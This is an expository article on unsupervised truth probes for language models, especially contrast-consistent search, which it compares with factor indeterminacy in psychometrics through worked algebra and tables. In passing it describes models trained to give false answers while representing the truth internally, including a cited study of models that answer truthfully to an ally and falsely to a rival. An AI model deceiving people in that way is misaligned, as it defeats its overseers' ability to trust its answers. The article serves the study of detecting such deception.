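# Factor indeterminacy and the identifiability of truth representations found without labels

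## What does a truth probe trained without labels do?

A truth probe is a small classifier that estimates whether a statement is true from a language model's internal state as the model reads it. Most truth probes learn from examples that people have marked true or false. Since 2022, researchers have also built probes that learn without such labels, relying instead on the logical rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They hope these probes will show what the model itself treats as true, regardless of what it writes. Whether they do depends partly on what can be determined from the data. Psychologists have argued for about a century over a similar question, whether test results uniquely determine the hidden factor, such as general intelligence, that they think the tests measure, but few authors have connected the two debates.

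### Activations, directions and probes

A language model passes a text through a stack of layers. At each layer, and at each word position, it computes a list of numbers called an activation, which Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, describes informally as a summary of the text so far. The lists are long: 4,096 numbers for GPT-J, an open model from 2021. One can treat each list as the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction is a line through this space, and a linear probe scores a text by how far its activation lies along that line. In practice the probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

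p(x) = σ(θ·φ(x) + b)

Here φ(x) is the activation for text x, θ is the list of weights (the direction), b is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function, which sends large positive totals towards 1 and large negative ones towards 0.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) traces the technique to Alain and Bengio in 2016. Kramár and colleagues' work at Google DeepMind informed the probes that now screen requests to Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. Probes add little computation, because the model has to compute the activations anyway. Engineers also tend to describe them generously. *Undercurrent* (2026), a paper on running probes inside live services, credits linear classifiers with recovering whether a model "believes" a statement.

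*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) looks inside a model instead of relying on its answers, because training can lead the model to give false ones. A model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and a model trained to please human raters may make errors that the raters cannot detect. If the model still computes some internal estimate of what is true, a probe might read that estimate directly.

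Training a probe on labels has two problems. First, people cannot label the questions they cannot answer, which are the ones where a reliable probe would be most useful. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of detecting an AI system that breaks the law in ways no human would notice. Second, even where labels exist, they record what the labellers think. Where the labellers and the model disagree, training pushes the probe towards the labellers' answer, and a probe that had found the model's own estimate would be marked wrong. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, say the one advantage of going without labels is that the method need not assume that the model's verdicts match those of human authors.

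### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues proposed a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS), which turns each yes-no question in a set into a contrast pair. "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one of the two is true, and the researcher can write both without knowing which. Other pairs of opposite answers also work, such as "positive" and "negative" for the sentiment of a film review. The researcher feeds both texts to the model and records an activation for each, usually at the last token (a word or piece of a word).

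The two activations in a pair differ in at least two ways. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true while the other is false. Burns and colleagues are interested only in the second difference, so they try to remove the first. They subtract the mean "yes" activation from each "yes" activation, and the mean "no" activation from each "no" activation.

To see what the subtraction does, suppose an activation has only two numbers, the first tracking the final word and the second tracking truth. For a question whose right answer is yes, the "yes" text gives (5, 1) and the "no" text gives (−5, −1). For a question whose right answer is no, the texts give (5, −1) and (−5, 1). Without the subtraction, a probe that read only the first number would return about 0.99 for every "yes" text and 0.01 for every "no" text. Its outputs would be confident and opposite on every pair, but it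 would answer yes to every question. The mean is (5, 0) for the "yes" texts and (−5, 0) for the "no" texts. Subtracting these means leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1) for the first question and (0, −1) and (0, 1) for the second, so only the number that tracks truth still varies.

The toy case also assumes that "yes" and "no" are the right answer equally often. If "yes" were right for both questions, the "yes" mean would be (5, 1), and subtracting it would remove truth along with the final word. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out that Burns and colleagues trained only on sets in which the two answers were equally common. Arranging that balance requires labels. Real activations only partly match the toy case. When Canavan and colleagues trained CCS on candidate solutions to school mathematics problems, training on only correct solutions made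 the probe significantly worse, as expected, but training on only incorrect solutions did not harm it.

Next comes the training of the probe. CCS looks for the weights θ and the constant b that make the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs, as small as possible. Write p⁺ for the probe's output on the "yes" text and p⁻ for its output on the "no" text. The consistency loss is

L_consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

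and it is zero when the two outputs add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. On its own this loss has a useless solution, since a probe that returns 0.5 for every text satisfies it perfectly. Burns and colleagues therefore add a confidence loss,

L_confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

which is small when at least one of the outputs is close to zero. The confidence loss would not do alone either, because a probe could return zero for both texts. Three possible pairs of outputs for the cat question show how the two work together:

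| Output for "Yes" (p⁺) | Output for "No" (p⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 are nearly ideal. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 are consistent but uninformative, so the confidence loss penalises them. With 0.9 and 0.8, the probe rates both "cats are mammals" and its denial as probably true, and both losses are large. Outputs of 0.4 and 0.4 give a total loss of 0.20, slightly lower than 0.5 and 0.5 give. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) uses 0.20 as a baseline and expects any informative probe to score below it. On new questions, the trained probes sometimes failed to do so, even where most of their answers were right.

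To answer a question, CCS averages the two estimates of "yes" that the pair provides:

p̃ = ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)]

The three cases give 0.9, 0.5 and 0.55. The last is a weak yes based on contradictory outputs, which shows how a probe can have a poor loss and still classify well.

The losses are the same for outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 as for 0.1 and 0.9. The probe therefore sorts the statements into two groups without indicating which group is true. To evaluate it, Burns and colleagues chose the assignment that better matched the test labels. Labels were otherwise used only to balance the data. Training starts from ten random directions, adjusts each in small steps to reduce the loss, and keeps the one with the lowest final loss.

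### A simpler rival

Burns and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't use the two losses. For each question, it subtracts the normalised "no" activation from the normalised "yes" activation. It then finds the first principal component of these differences, the direction in which they vary most. Questions whose differences fall on one side of zero along this direction get one answer, and those on the other side get the opposite answer. In the toy case, the differences are (0, 2) and (0, −2). These vary only in the second number, so the method finds the truth direction.

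The reasoning is that the two texts of a pair are almost identical except in their truth, so truth should account for most of the difference between their activations. This is an assumption about salience, the share of the variation that a feature accounts for. The formula has no term for probabilities or negation.

The method needs no labels because its result doesn't depend on which text in each pair is marked true. If dᵢ is the difference for question i, the first principal component is the unit vector v that maximizes the sum of the squares (v·dᵢ)². Swapping the two texts of a pair turns dᵢ into −dᵢ and leaves (v·dᵢ)² unchanged. Vicidomini states this as a lemma, which says that scrambling which member of each pair counts as true gives the same line, with only its orientation left open. He is also careful about what "without labels" covers. Writing his own pairs, such as "The Sun is a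 star" and "The Sun is a planet", takes some knowledge of astronomy. The yes-no pairs of CCS require only that each question have exactly one right answer. But both methods are still given a good deal of information, namely which texts belong together as opposites.

### What the 2022 experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested six models (RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-J, T5, UnifiedQA and T0), all small and old by 2026 standards. They used ten datasets, covering the sentiment of reviews, the topics of news and encyclopaedia articles, inference from one sentence to another, the completion of short stories, reading comprehension and everyday physical reasoning. They took 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from one) and worded each example in about nine ways. As a baseline, they prompted the model for an answer and took the one it assigned the higher probability, after shifting the threshold so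 that each answer was chosen half the time. As a ceiling, they trained an ordinary probe with labels. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over datasets and wordings. The overall mean leaves out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 | Mean without T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
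| Asking the model | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 90.5 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 71.2 |
| First principal component | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 65.3 | 70.1 |
| Probe with labels | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 83.7 |

CCS beat the baseline by four points on average, which is about a quarter of the gap between the baseline and the probe trained with labels. Its accuracy also varied less across wordings, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for asking the model. The principal component came within about one point of CCS, which suggests that most of CCS's accuracy comes from the contrast pairs and little from the losses.

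A probe can score well above chance without having learned anything. Roger found that probes with random weights averaged 75% on some of the easier datasets. This is possible because the evaluation swaps the answers of any probe that scores below 50%, and because many directions carry some information about the right answer. CCS still did better than the random probes.

Results on Llama-2-7b, a somewhat newer model, vary by dataset. When Schouten and Bloem read the activation at the answer itself, using 30 random starts per dataset, they obtained accuracies of 99% or 100% on simple statements about cities, comparisons and Spanish-English translations, and 87% on film reviews. Accuracy was not far from chance on two of the harder datasets from the 2022 study, at 59% on one about cause and effect and 54% on one about inference between sentences.

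In 2022, Burns and colleagues mainly wanted a method that would keep working when a model's output is false, so they put a string of absurdly wrong answers in front of each question (for instance, that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon). The accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. They also report that the other five models hardly reacted to the prefix, and that a prefix of correct answers had much the same effect as the wrong ones. The strangeness of the input may therefore have caused the drop, even though the result looks like a model that holds on to the truth while writing something else. They did not test any model that was actively lying.

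"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" also reports a second, cleaner test. It gave DeBERTa product reviews with the word "positive" or "negative" placed in the middle of the text, where the model's output at the end should reveal little about that word. The output was correct 71.6% of the time and CCS 93.7%, so what CCS found was more than a copy of the output. It also wasn't specific to one dataset. Probes trained only on the Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, slightly better than probes trained on each dataset separately.

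These numbers can't show whose view of the truth the probe reads. People supplied the test labels, for questions that people can answer. On such questions, "this is true" and "a person would say this is true" nearly always agree, so a probe for either would get about the same score.

### When would the direction be the model's belief?

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features of the questions can satisfy the losses as well as truth can. They therefore reject Burns and colleagues' claim that truth satisfies consistency properties which few other features of a language model are likely to satisfy. The argument for reading these results as the discovery of knowledge depends on that claim, because if it held, a search for a direction with those properties should find truth or something close to it. The claim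 seems plausible because most things that a model represents, such as the topic or language of a text, do not reverse when "Yes" becomes "No".

The model's belief here means the internal estimate of truth that the model itself relies on, as opposed to its estimate of what someone else thinks. For a direction found by CCS to be the model's belief, the model must first form such an estimate for the given statement. Burns and colleagues concede that the ability to do so is not enough, because the model must also be evaluating the statement at that moment, and they do not know when it does. The estimate must also be present in the activation that the researcher reads, in a form that a single direction can capture, and it must assign opposite truth values to a statement and its negation. These conditions would make the belief one of the solutions CCS could reach. For CCS to have found it, every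 other solution within reach must either classify statements the same way or be ruled out by something other than the losses.

Statisticians have a word for that last requirement. A quantity is identifiable if the data, together with the stated assumptions, fix it uniquely.

If our only data is that x + y = 10, neither x nor y is identifiable, because 3 and 7 fit as well as 5 and 5. If we also assume that x − y = 2, both are identifiable, with x = 6 and y = 4.

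More data of the first kind would not have helped, because repeated measurements of x + y, however precise, do not determine x.

The same thing happens with probes, even when they are trained with labels. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies models that give true answers to an ally and false ones to a rival. On the ally trials, the true answer is always the answer the model is supposed to give, so training a probe for one is the same calculation as training a probe for the other. A truth probe trained only on those trials scored 0.006 where the two differed, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, which means it ranked the answers almost exactly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of trial, from the same layer of the same models, scored 1.000. It had about twice as many examples, but a shortage of examples would have pushed the first probe's score towards 0.5,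 not towards zero. CCS replaces the labels with a consistency constraint, but it carries the same risk, because the probe could find any other feature that satisfies the constraint as well as truth does.

A probe's verdicts could be identifiable even though its direction is not. Roger ran CCS twenty times, forcing each new direction to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones, and accuracy declined only slightly, so the direction is not unique. Burns and colleagues replied that they had never claimed it was, and that what mattered to them was whether the directions classify statements differently. Their reply is reasonable, because different directions can give the same verdicts. If true statements cluster around (1, 1) and false ones around (−1, −1), for example, a probe can use either coordinate to separate them perfectly, even though the two directions are orthogonal. But twenty probes that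 agree about film reviews may still disagree about a statement that most people believe but that is false by the model's own estimate. Roger's datasets don't test this, because their labels record answers that people already had.

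## Why do psychological tests not fix the factor they are said to measure?

Intelligence tests raise a similar question of identifiability, and psychologists have worked out its mathematics in detail. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman used children's school grades to show that people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* reports that researchers have since found the same pattern many times, across cultures and populations. Spearman explained the pattern by proposing a single general ability that contributes to every task. According to *Learning Abilities and Disabilities*, he called this ability g to avoid the many connotations of the word "intelligence".

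g is a common factor, an unobserved variable that supposedly causes the correlations among several observed ones. Steiger, in *Factor Analysis in the 1980’s and the 1990’s*, illustrates the idea with house fires. The number of fire engines at a fire correlates with the damage, because larger fires draw more engines and burn more property. Among fires of the same size, the correlation disappears. Spearman likewise expected that among people with equal g, scores on different tests would be uncorrelated. Unlike the size of a fire, which anyone can measure, g is known to psychologists only through the tests.

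### The common factor model

Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, writes the common factor model as

x = Λξ + ε

Here x is the list of one person's scores on p tests, and ξ is a shorter list of that person's values on m common factors, known as factor scores. Λ is a table of loadings, which are the weights of each factor in each test score. ε is the part of each score that the common factors don't account for, which can come from a skill that only one test requires or from a lucky guess.

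With a single factor, each test has its own short equation:

xⱼ = λⱼξ + εⱼ

Psychologists usually scale both the test scores and the factor to have mean 0 and variance 1. In the model, the factor must be uncorrelated with every leftover εⱼ, and the leftovers must be uncorrelated with one another.

Under these conditions, the correlation between two tests is simply the product of their loadings. Johnson (2014), in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis*, gives an example of four tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The first two tests correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, the first and third at 0.40, and the second and third at 0.30. One can also work backwards from the correlations to the loadings:

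λ₁² = r₁₂r₁₃ / r₂₃ = 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64

This makes λ₁ equal to 0.8. With four tests, the data can also contradict the model, because a single factor requires r₁₂r₃₄, r₁₃r₂₄ and r₁₄r₂₃ to be equal. In Johnson's example, all three products are 0.096. Researchers can therefore check, without observing the factor, whether one factor could account for the scores. Steiger writes that the early factor analysts, especially Spearman, found this almost magical.

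The check shows only that some variable with these loadings could underlie the tests. Researchers usually also want to know how much of it each person has.

### Sign, rotation and factor indeterminacy

The loadings are not identifiable if there are too few tests. With only two tests, a correlation of 0.48 could come from loadings of 0.8 and 0.6, or of 0.96 and 0.5. More tests solve that problem, but they don't determine the sign of each factor, the rotation when there are several factors, or the factor scores.

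The correlations don't determine the sign of the loadings, because the calculation above gives λ₁², and −0.8 has the same square as 0.8. If we reverse the sign of every loading and every person's factor score, each product λⱼξ stays the same, and so do all the correlations. The factor then measures lack of ability instead of ability. This matters little, since anyone who knows whether a high score on a test means more or less ability can choose the right sign.

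Rotation replaces a set of factors with mixtures of them that explain the correlations equally well, so it requires at least two factors. Suppose two vocabulary tests load 0.8 on a verbal factor V and zero on a spatial factor S, while two map-reading tests load 0.8 on S and zero on V. Tests of the same type then correlate at 0.64, and tests of different types at zero. If we replace V and S with the mixtures G = (V + S)/√2 and D = (V − S)/√2, the vocabulary tests load 0.566 on both G and D, and the map-reading tests load 0.566 on G and −0.566 on D. Every correlation stays the same. Two vocabulary tests still correlate at 0.566² + 0.566² = 0.64, and a vocabulary test and a map-reading test still correlate at 0.566² − 0.566² = 0.

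A psychologist who uses V and S will report two separate abilities, while one who uses G and D will report a general ability and a leaning towards words or towards space. The correlations fit both descriptions equally well, so psychologists choose a rotation by another rule, such as L. L. Thurstone's preference for tables of loadings with many values near zero. The two descriptions still contain the same information, because anyone who knows V and S for each person can calculate G and D, and vice versa.

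Factor indeterminacy means that many different sets of factor scores fit the same data perfectly, even when there is only one factor, its sign is settled and its loadings are known exactly. Johnson notes that authors often confuse this with rotation. Psychologists who rotate factors choose new axes within a space of variables they have already settled on, whereas factor indeterminacy leaves the space itself undetermined.

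### Two sets of scores for the same three tests

If three tests each have a loading of 0.5, every pair correlates at 0.25. For each person we know three numbers, x₁, x₂ and x₃, but the model has four unknowns, the factor ξ and the leftovers ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃. For a single person, any value of ξ fits, because we can choose each leftover to make its equation true. Across a population the choice is narrower, because ξ must have a variance of 1, and ξ and the leftovers must all be uncorrelated with one another. We could not set ξ to zero for everyone, for example, because its variance would then be 0.

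These conditions still allow more than one solution. The factor and the three leftovers must all be uncorrelated, which takes four independent dimensions of variation, but three tests supply only three. Peeters credits this argument to the American mathematician Edwin B. Wilson. In general, p leftovers and m factors take p + m dimensions, and p tests supply at most p.

To find out how much freedom remains, we can split the factor into a part that the tests predict and a part that they don't. Define

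S = Σ λⱼ²/(1 − λⱼ²)

Each term of this sum divides the variance that a test owes to the factor by the variance it owes to everything else. For a loading of 0.5, this is 0.25/0.75, or one third, so three tests give S = 1. The best linear prediction of the factor is

ξ̂ = [1/(1 + S)] × Σ [λⱼ/(1 − λⱼ²)] xⱼ

With these three tests, every weight comes to one third, so the best prediction is the plain average of the three scores. Calculating it takes only the loadings and the test scores. For a single factor, Peeters' general formula for the squared correlation between the factor and its best prediction reduces to

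ρ² = S/(1 + S)

which is 0.5 here. ρ² is also the variance of the prediction. The average of three standardised scores that correlate at 0.25 has a variance of (3 + 6 × 0.25)/9, which is indeed 0.5.

The factor needs a variance of 1, so it must contain something else:

ξ = ξ̂ + u

The remainder u only needs to have a variance of 1 − ρ², here 0.5, and be uncorrelated with the tests. We can therefore make u by tossing a fair coin for each person and setting it to 0.71 for heads and −0.71 for tails. In the table, set A adds u to each person's average, and set B subtracts it.

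| Person | Average of the three tests | Coin | Factor score, set A | Factor score, set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1.0 | heads | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| Ben | 1.0 | tails | 0.29 | 1.71 |
| Cara | −0.5 | heads | 0.21 | −1.21 |
| Dan | 0.0 | tails | −0.71 | 0.71 |

Both sets satisfy the model exactly in the whole population. In set A, each leftover is εⱼ = xⱼ − 0.5ξ, so every equation holds for every person. The factor's variance is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Its covariance with each test is 0.5, which comes entirely from the average because the coin is unrelated to the tests. The covariance between the factor and a leftover is therefore 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0, and between two leftovers it is 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 0. The same calculation works for set B.

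Yet the two sets are uncorrelated. The average they share contributes 0.5 to their covariance, and their opposite remainders contribute −0.5. A psychologist using set A would rank Ann first of the four and Dan last, but one using set B would rank Ben first and Dan second.

Neither the test scores nor the model's equations rule out a coin toss as part of intelligence, though nobody believes it is one. If the model also requires the factor to follow a bell curve, drawing the remainder u from a bell curve instead gives the same correlations. The shape of u can still affect how the factor is interpreted. Johnson compares a symmetric u with a skewed one that fits the tests equally well. Only the skewed one would suggest that a small group of people had exceptionally high ability.

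### Guttman's minimum correlation

The same subtraction works for any ρ². Two candidates that share a prediction and have opposite remainders correlate at

ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1

This is Guttman's minimum correlation, the lowest correlation possible between two sets of factor scores that both fit the model exactly. It is named after the social scientist Louis Guttman, who published it in 1955. The minimum rises with the number of tests and with the size of their loadings:

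| Tests | S | ρ² | Minimum correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, with loadings of 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Four, with loadings of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 | 2.86 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Thirty, with loadings of 0.5 | 10.00 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

With thirty tests, any two sets of scores that fit will rank people in a broadly similar order. The four tests in the middle row are Johnson's. He points out that a minimum correlation of 0.48 means one set of scores may predict only 23% of the variance of another.

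Peeters represents each variable as an arrow of length one, with the correlation between two variables equal to the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Every candidate for the factor makes the same angle with the direction of the prediction, so the candidates form a cone around it. With three tests, this angle is 45 degrees, so two candidates on opposite sides of the cone are 90 degrees apart and therefore uncorrelated. With thirty tests, the angle shrinks to about 17 degrees, and opposite candidates are about 35 degrees apart.

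The minimum correlation is the worst case. If two candidates' remainders are unrelated, like two separate series of coin tosses, the candidates correlate at ρ², because they share only the prediction. For the three tests, this correlation is 0.5, which is still low for two supposed measurements of the same ability.

Johnson suspects that the minimum correlation is often negative. He observes that many correlations in research on intelligence are between 0.3 and 0.6. If ρ were also in that range, the minimum correlation would be between −0.82 and −0.28, and people who scored high on one candidate would tend to score low on another. But ρ is probably higher in most studies, since it combines information from several tests. Three tests that correlate with one another at only 0.3 give a ρ of 0.75 and a minimum correlation slightly above zero.

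Collecting data from more people does not help. Steiger stresses that factor indeterminacy exists in the population as a whole and has nothing to do with sampling. Even with the loadings known exactly, as in the example, each additional test-taker would add three known scores and four unknowns.

### Why not use the prediction as the factor?

Dropping the remainder and calling ξ̂ the factor would break the conditions of the model, even though the tests determine ξ̂ completely and no other combination of the scores correlates more highly with the factor. In the three-test example, the variance of ξ̂ is 0.5 instead of 1. If we subtract 0.5 times the average from each score, the leftovers correlate with one another at −0.2, where the model requires zero.

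Johnson proves that no linear combination of the three tests equals the factor. If one did, the part of each test that the factor leaves unexplained would also be a combination of the tests. The factor and these three parts are mutually uncorrelated, so they need four dimensions, but three tests span at most three. A linear model can either explain all the correlations between the tests by a common cause or have a factor that the tests determine, but not both. Principal components are combinations of the observed variables, so those variables fully determine them, but they leave some of the correlations unexplained.

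Johnson adds that the remainder makes the factor worse at predicting the test scores, because it is noise with respect to the tests. Psychologists who prefer the factor to its prediction therefore give up some predictive accuracy to explain the scores by a common cause. This seems reasonable if they believe such a cause exists, but the average is enough if they only want a useful summary of the scores.

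### What the indeterminacy means

Wilson raised the problem in 1928, when he reviewed Spearman's book *The Abilities of Man* and pointed out that many different variables could serve as g. Spearman replied the next year. According to *Extending the debate between Spearman and Wilson 1929* (2014), he wanted to eliminate the indeterminacy. The 2014 paper has the more modest goal of calculating scores that reproduce the correlations between tests as exactly as possible, and it concludes that achieving this would not remove the indeterminacy.

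In the early 1930s the English mathematician H. T. H. Piaggio split g into a determinate and an indeterminate part and showed how to build rival factors by varying the indeterminate part. He also showed that this part vanishes as the number of suitable tests approaches infinity. The title of his 1933 paper describes g as "real and unique except in sign", so he apparently accepted that the factor could be reversed. In 1955 Guttman covered models with several correlated factors and gave critics a measure, the minimum correlation, of how far two versions of the same factor could diverge.

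Psychologists then neglected the question for long periods. Steiger (1979), in *Factor Indeterminacy in the 1930’s and the 1970’s Some Interesting Parallels*, reports that they forgot the first debate as models with several factors became popular, and later repeated many of its arguments. Peter Schönemann and Ming-Mei Wang helped reopen the debate in 1972 with new results on the minimum correlation and examples from real data.

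Peeters notes that psychometricians, the specialists in psychological measurement, traditionally assumed that one of the many candidates was the true factor. Each person would then have one level of the ability, which the tests would measure imperfectly. On this view, ρ², which measures how well the tests predict the true factor, matters much more than the distance between two constructed candidates, because at most one of them can be the true factor.

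Seen this way, the problem resembles unreliable measurement. Ward's *Factor Indeterminacy in Generalizability Theory* shows that, for a design that only repeats a measurement, the extent of the indeterminacy depends on the reliability of the data, and Guttman's minimum correlation is a lower-bound estimate of that reliability. In the three-test example, the standard formula for combining equivalent tests gives the average a reliability of 3 × 0.25/(1 + 2 × 0.25) = 0.5. This equals ρ² and is above the minimum correlation of zero, which is consistent with Ward's result.

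The statistician David Bartholomew made a similar argument in the 1980s, saying that psychometricians had treated the factor as a fixed unknown number when they should have treated it as a random variable. The model and a person's test scores then give a probability distribution for that person's factor score. If the factor and the leftovers follow bell curves, this distribution has mean ξ̂ and variance 1 − ρ². Ann's average of 1.0 gives a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 2.4, or from the 35th to the 99th percentile of the population. The measurement is very uncertain, but Bartholomew saw no paradox in that.

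Michael Maraun rejected this reply in a 1996 article, which the journal *Multivariate Behavioral Research* published with responses in a special issue. He argued that the model's equations alone define what a common factor of a set of tests is, so every variable that satisfies them is fully a common factor. Someone who speaks of one true factor hidden among the candidates is adding an idea that the model does not contain.

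One critic objected that this reasoning would also rule out nearly all methods of psychological measurement, including item response theory, a family of models that relate each test answer to an underlying trait. The critic proposed that psychologists first define a domain of behaviour and then treat the tests as a selection from it. Steiger had already attacked earlier defences of this kind. They assume that the factors behind the present tests also lie behind an infinite supply of unwritten tests, and he saw no way to define that supply without circularity.

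Peeters agrees with Bartholomew that researchers should report the uncertainty, but argues that reporting it does not remove the problem. The centre of Ann's distribution is still the prediction, and the predictions vary too little and leave correlated leftovers. There are still infinitely many other ways to assign scores, and when ρ² is 0.5, quite plausible ones can give the same people very different scores. Peeters also concludes that if the same loadings fit very different sets of scores, a researcher cannot strictly infer from the loadings what the factor is.

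Bartholomew's interval also depends on the bell curves. Without them, one would need a probability distribution over nearly every form that the remainder could take, and Johnson sees no way to choose one without begging the question. He suggests using Chebyshev's inequality instead, which guarantees that at least 95% of values lie within 4.47 standard deviations of the mean for any distribution with a finite variance. In the three-test example, at least 95% of people therefore have a factor score within about 3.2 of their average, a range so wide that it gives almost no information about any one of them.

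All sides accept the algebra, but they disagree about whether a single real variable causes the test scores, which can't be settled by algebra. If people have one general ability that causes their scores, the rival candidates are only constructions, and Bartholomew's interval is a sensible description of what we know about Ann. But that ability's existence is an assumption, and the model's good fit does not confirm it, because the coin-toss scores fit just as well. A psychologist would need evidence from outside the tests to tell the real factor from its rivals.

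Johnson points out that two groups could have the same distribution of test scores and the same loadings but different underlying factors, if the factors differed only in the part unrelated to the tests. A study looking for such a difference would not detect it.

Most people who use factor analysis never encounter factor indeterminacy. Waller (2023), in *Breaking Our Silence on Factor Score Indeterminacy*, finds that few textbooks that teach the model mention the problem, nearly a century after Wilson described it. *Factor Indeterminacy as Metrological Uncertainty* (2019) treats it as a form of measurement uncertainty, which physical scientists routinely report, and warns that it blurs the link between a factor and the concept it is supposed to represent. Johnson attributes part of the neglect to software. Popular programs calculate factor scores by one of two standard methods, both of which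 combine the test scores, and there is no standard way to report how far other scores could differ. For the three tests above, one of these methods would give Ann and Ben a score of 1.0 each, which is their average.

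## Which of these problems carry over from test scores to activations?

To apply the factor model to a language model, a researcher must choose what to treat as the people and the tests. One option is to treat each statement as a person and each number in its activation as a test score, which gives each statement 4,096 scores in GPT-J. Another is to word each proposition in several ways, such as "Are cats mammals?" and "True or false: a cat is a mammal", and treat each wording as a test. Burns and colleagues used between 8 and 13 wordings for each dataset.

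| In psychology | Coordinates as tests | Wordings as tests |
|---|---|---|
| Person | A statement | A proposition, however worded |
| Test | One of the thousands of numbers in an activation | One wording |
| Test score | The value of that number | The probe's output for that wording |
| Common factor | The model's estimate that the statement is true | A belief that stays the same across wordings |
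| Leftover | Whatever else affects that number, such as the topic | The model's reaction to that particular wording |

Peeters also describes the factor model as a linear autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and rebuilds the input from them. But this comparison concerns networks that represent data through hidden variables, whereas researchers fit a probe to a network that already exists. The two correspondences in the table are therefore inferences from the factor model, not findings from research on probes.

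### Computed scores and hidden causes

The weights and the activation completely determine a linear probe's output, so in factor analysis terms the output is a component, not a common factor. Guttman's minimum correlation doesn't apply to it, because no part of the output is left to be filled in at random.

Indeterminacy arises only if we treat belief as an unobserved variable that causes the activations. The activation vector is then x in the equation x = Λξ + ε, belief is ξ, and a linear probe can at best compute ξ̂, a prediction of ξ.

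Whether factor indeterminacy carries over to activations depends on what "belief" means. If it means an estimate of truth that the model relies on, the estimate must appear somewhere in the activations, because the later layers receive no other input. A coin toss that left no trace in the activations could not affect the model's answers. Psychologists can't rule out rival factors this way because they see only the test scores, not the processes that produced them.

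A probe, however, reads only one direction in the activations of one layer at one word position. Any part of the model's estimate that it misses would be a remainder in the psychologists' sense, but the researcher could look for it by recording more of the network.

### Thousands of coordinates

Even if belief is an unobserved cause, thousands of coordinates could determine it almost completely. Suppose belief has a loading of only 0.1 on each of 4,096 coordinates, so it accounts for 1% of each coordinate's variance. Every term in the sum S is then 0.01/0.99, so S is about 41.4 and ρ² = 41.4/42.4, or about 0.98. The minimum correlation between any two sets of belief scores that fit the model is about 0.95, so they would be nearly interchangeable.

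This calculation assumes that the leftovers are independent, so among statements with the same belief score, knowing one coordinate doesn't help predict another. That is doubtful because all the coordinates come from the same computation, and the other things a model represents about a text can also spread over many of them. Farquhar and colleagues randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to prompts containing film reviews and plotted the first three principal components of the activations. The points separated mainly by the added word and less clearly by whether the review was positive.

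The effect of such shared variation depends on its pattern. Suppose a second feature, unrelated to belief, has a loading of 0.3 on every coordinate. Belief and this feature then enter every coordinate in the same proportion, so no choice of weights can separate them. ρ² falls to 0.10 and the minimum correlation to −0.80, and adding more such coordinates would hardly help. But if the second feature has a loading of 0.3 on half the coordinates and −0.3 on the other half, a plain average cancels it, and ρ² returns to 0.98.

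In thousands of dimensions, two unrelated patterns are rarely close to parallel. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) reports an average cosine of 0.02 between random directions and those found by CCS, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. The damaging case is therefore probably uncommon, although features related in meaning might lie closer together. In the milder case, the scores are nearly determinate but the rotation is not. The activations contain two common factors, and the correlations among the activations do not show whether to describe these factors as belief and the other feature or as two mixtures of both.

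### A handful of wordings

If the wordings are the tests, there are far fewer of them, and the indeterminacy can be large. The following values again assume independent leftovers:

| Wordings | Loading of each | ρ² | Minimum correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Four | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Nine | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Four | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Nine | 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

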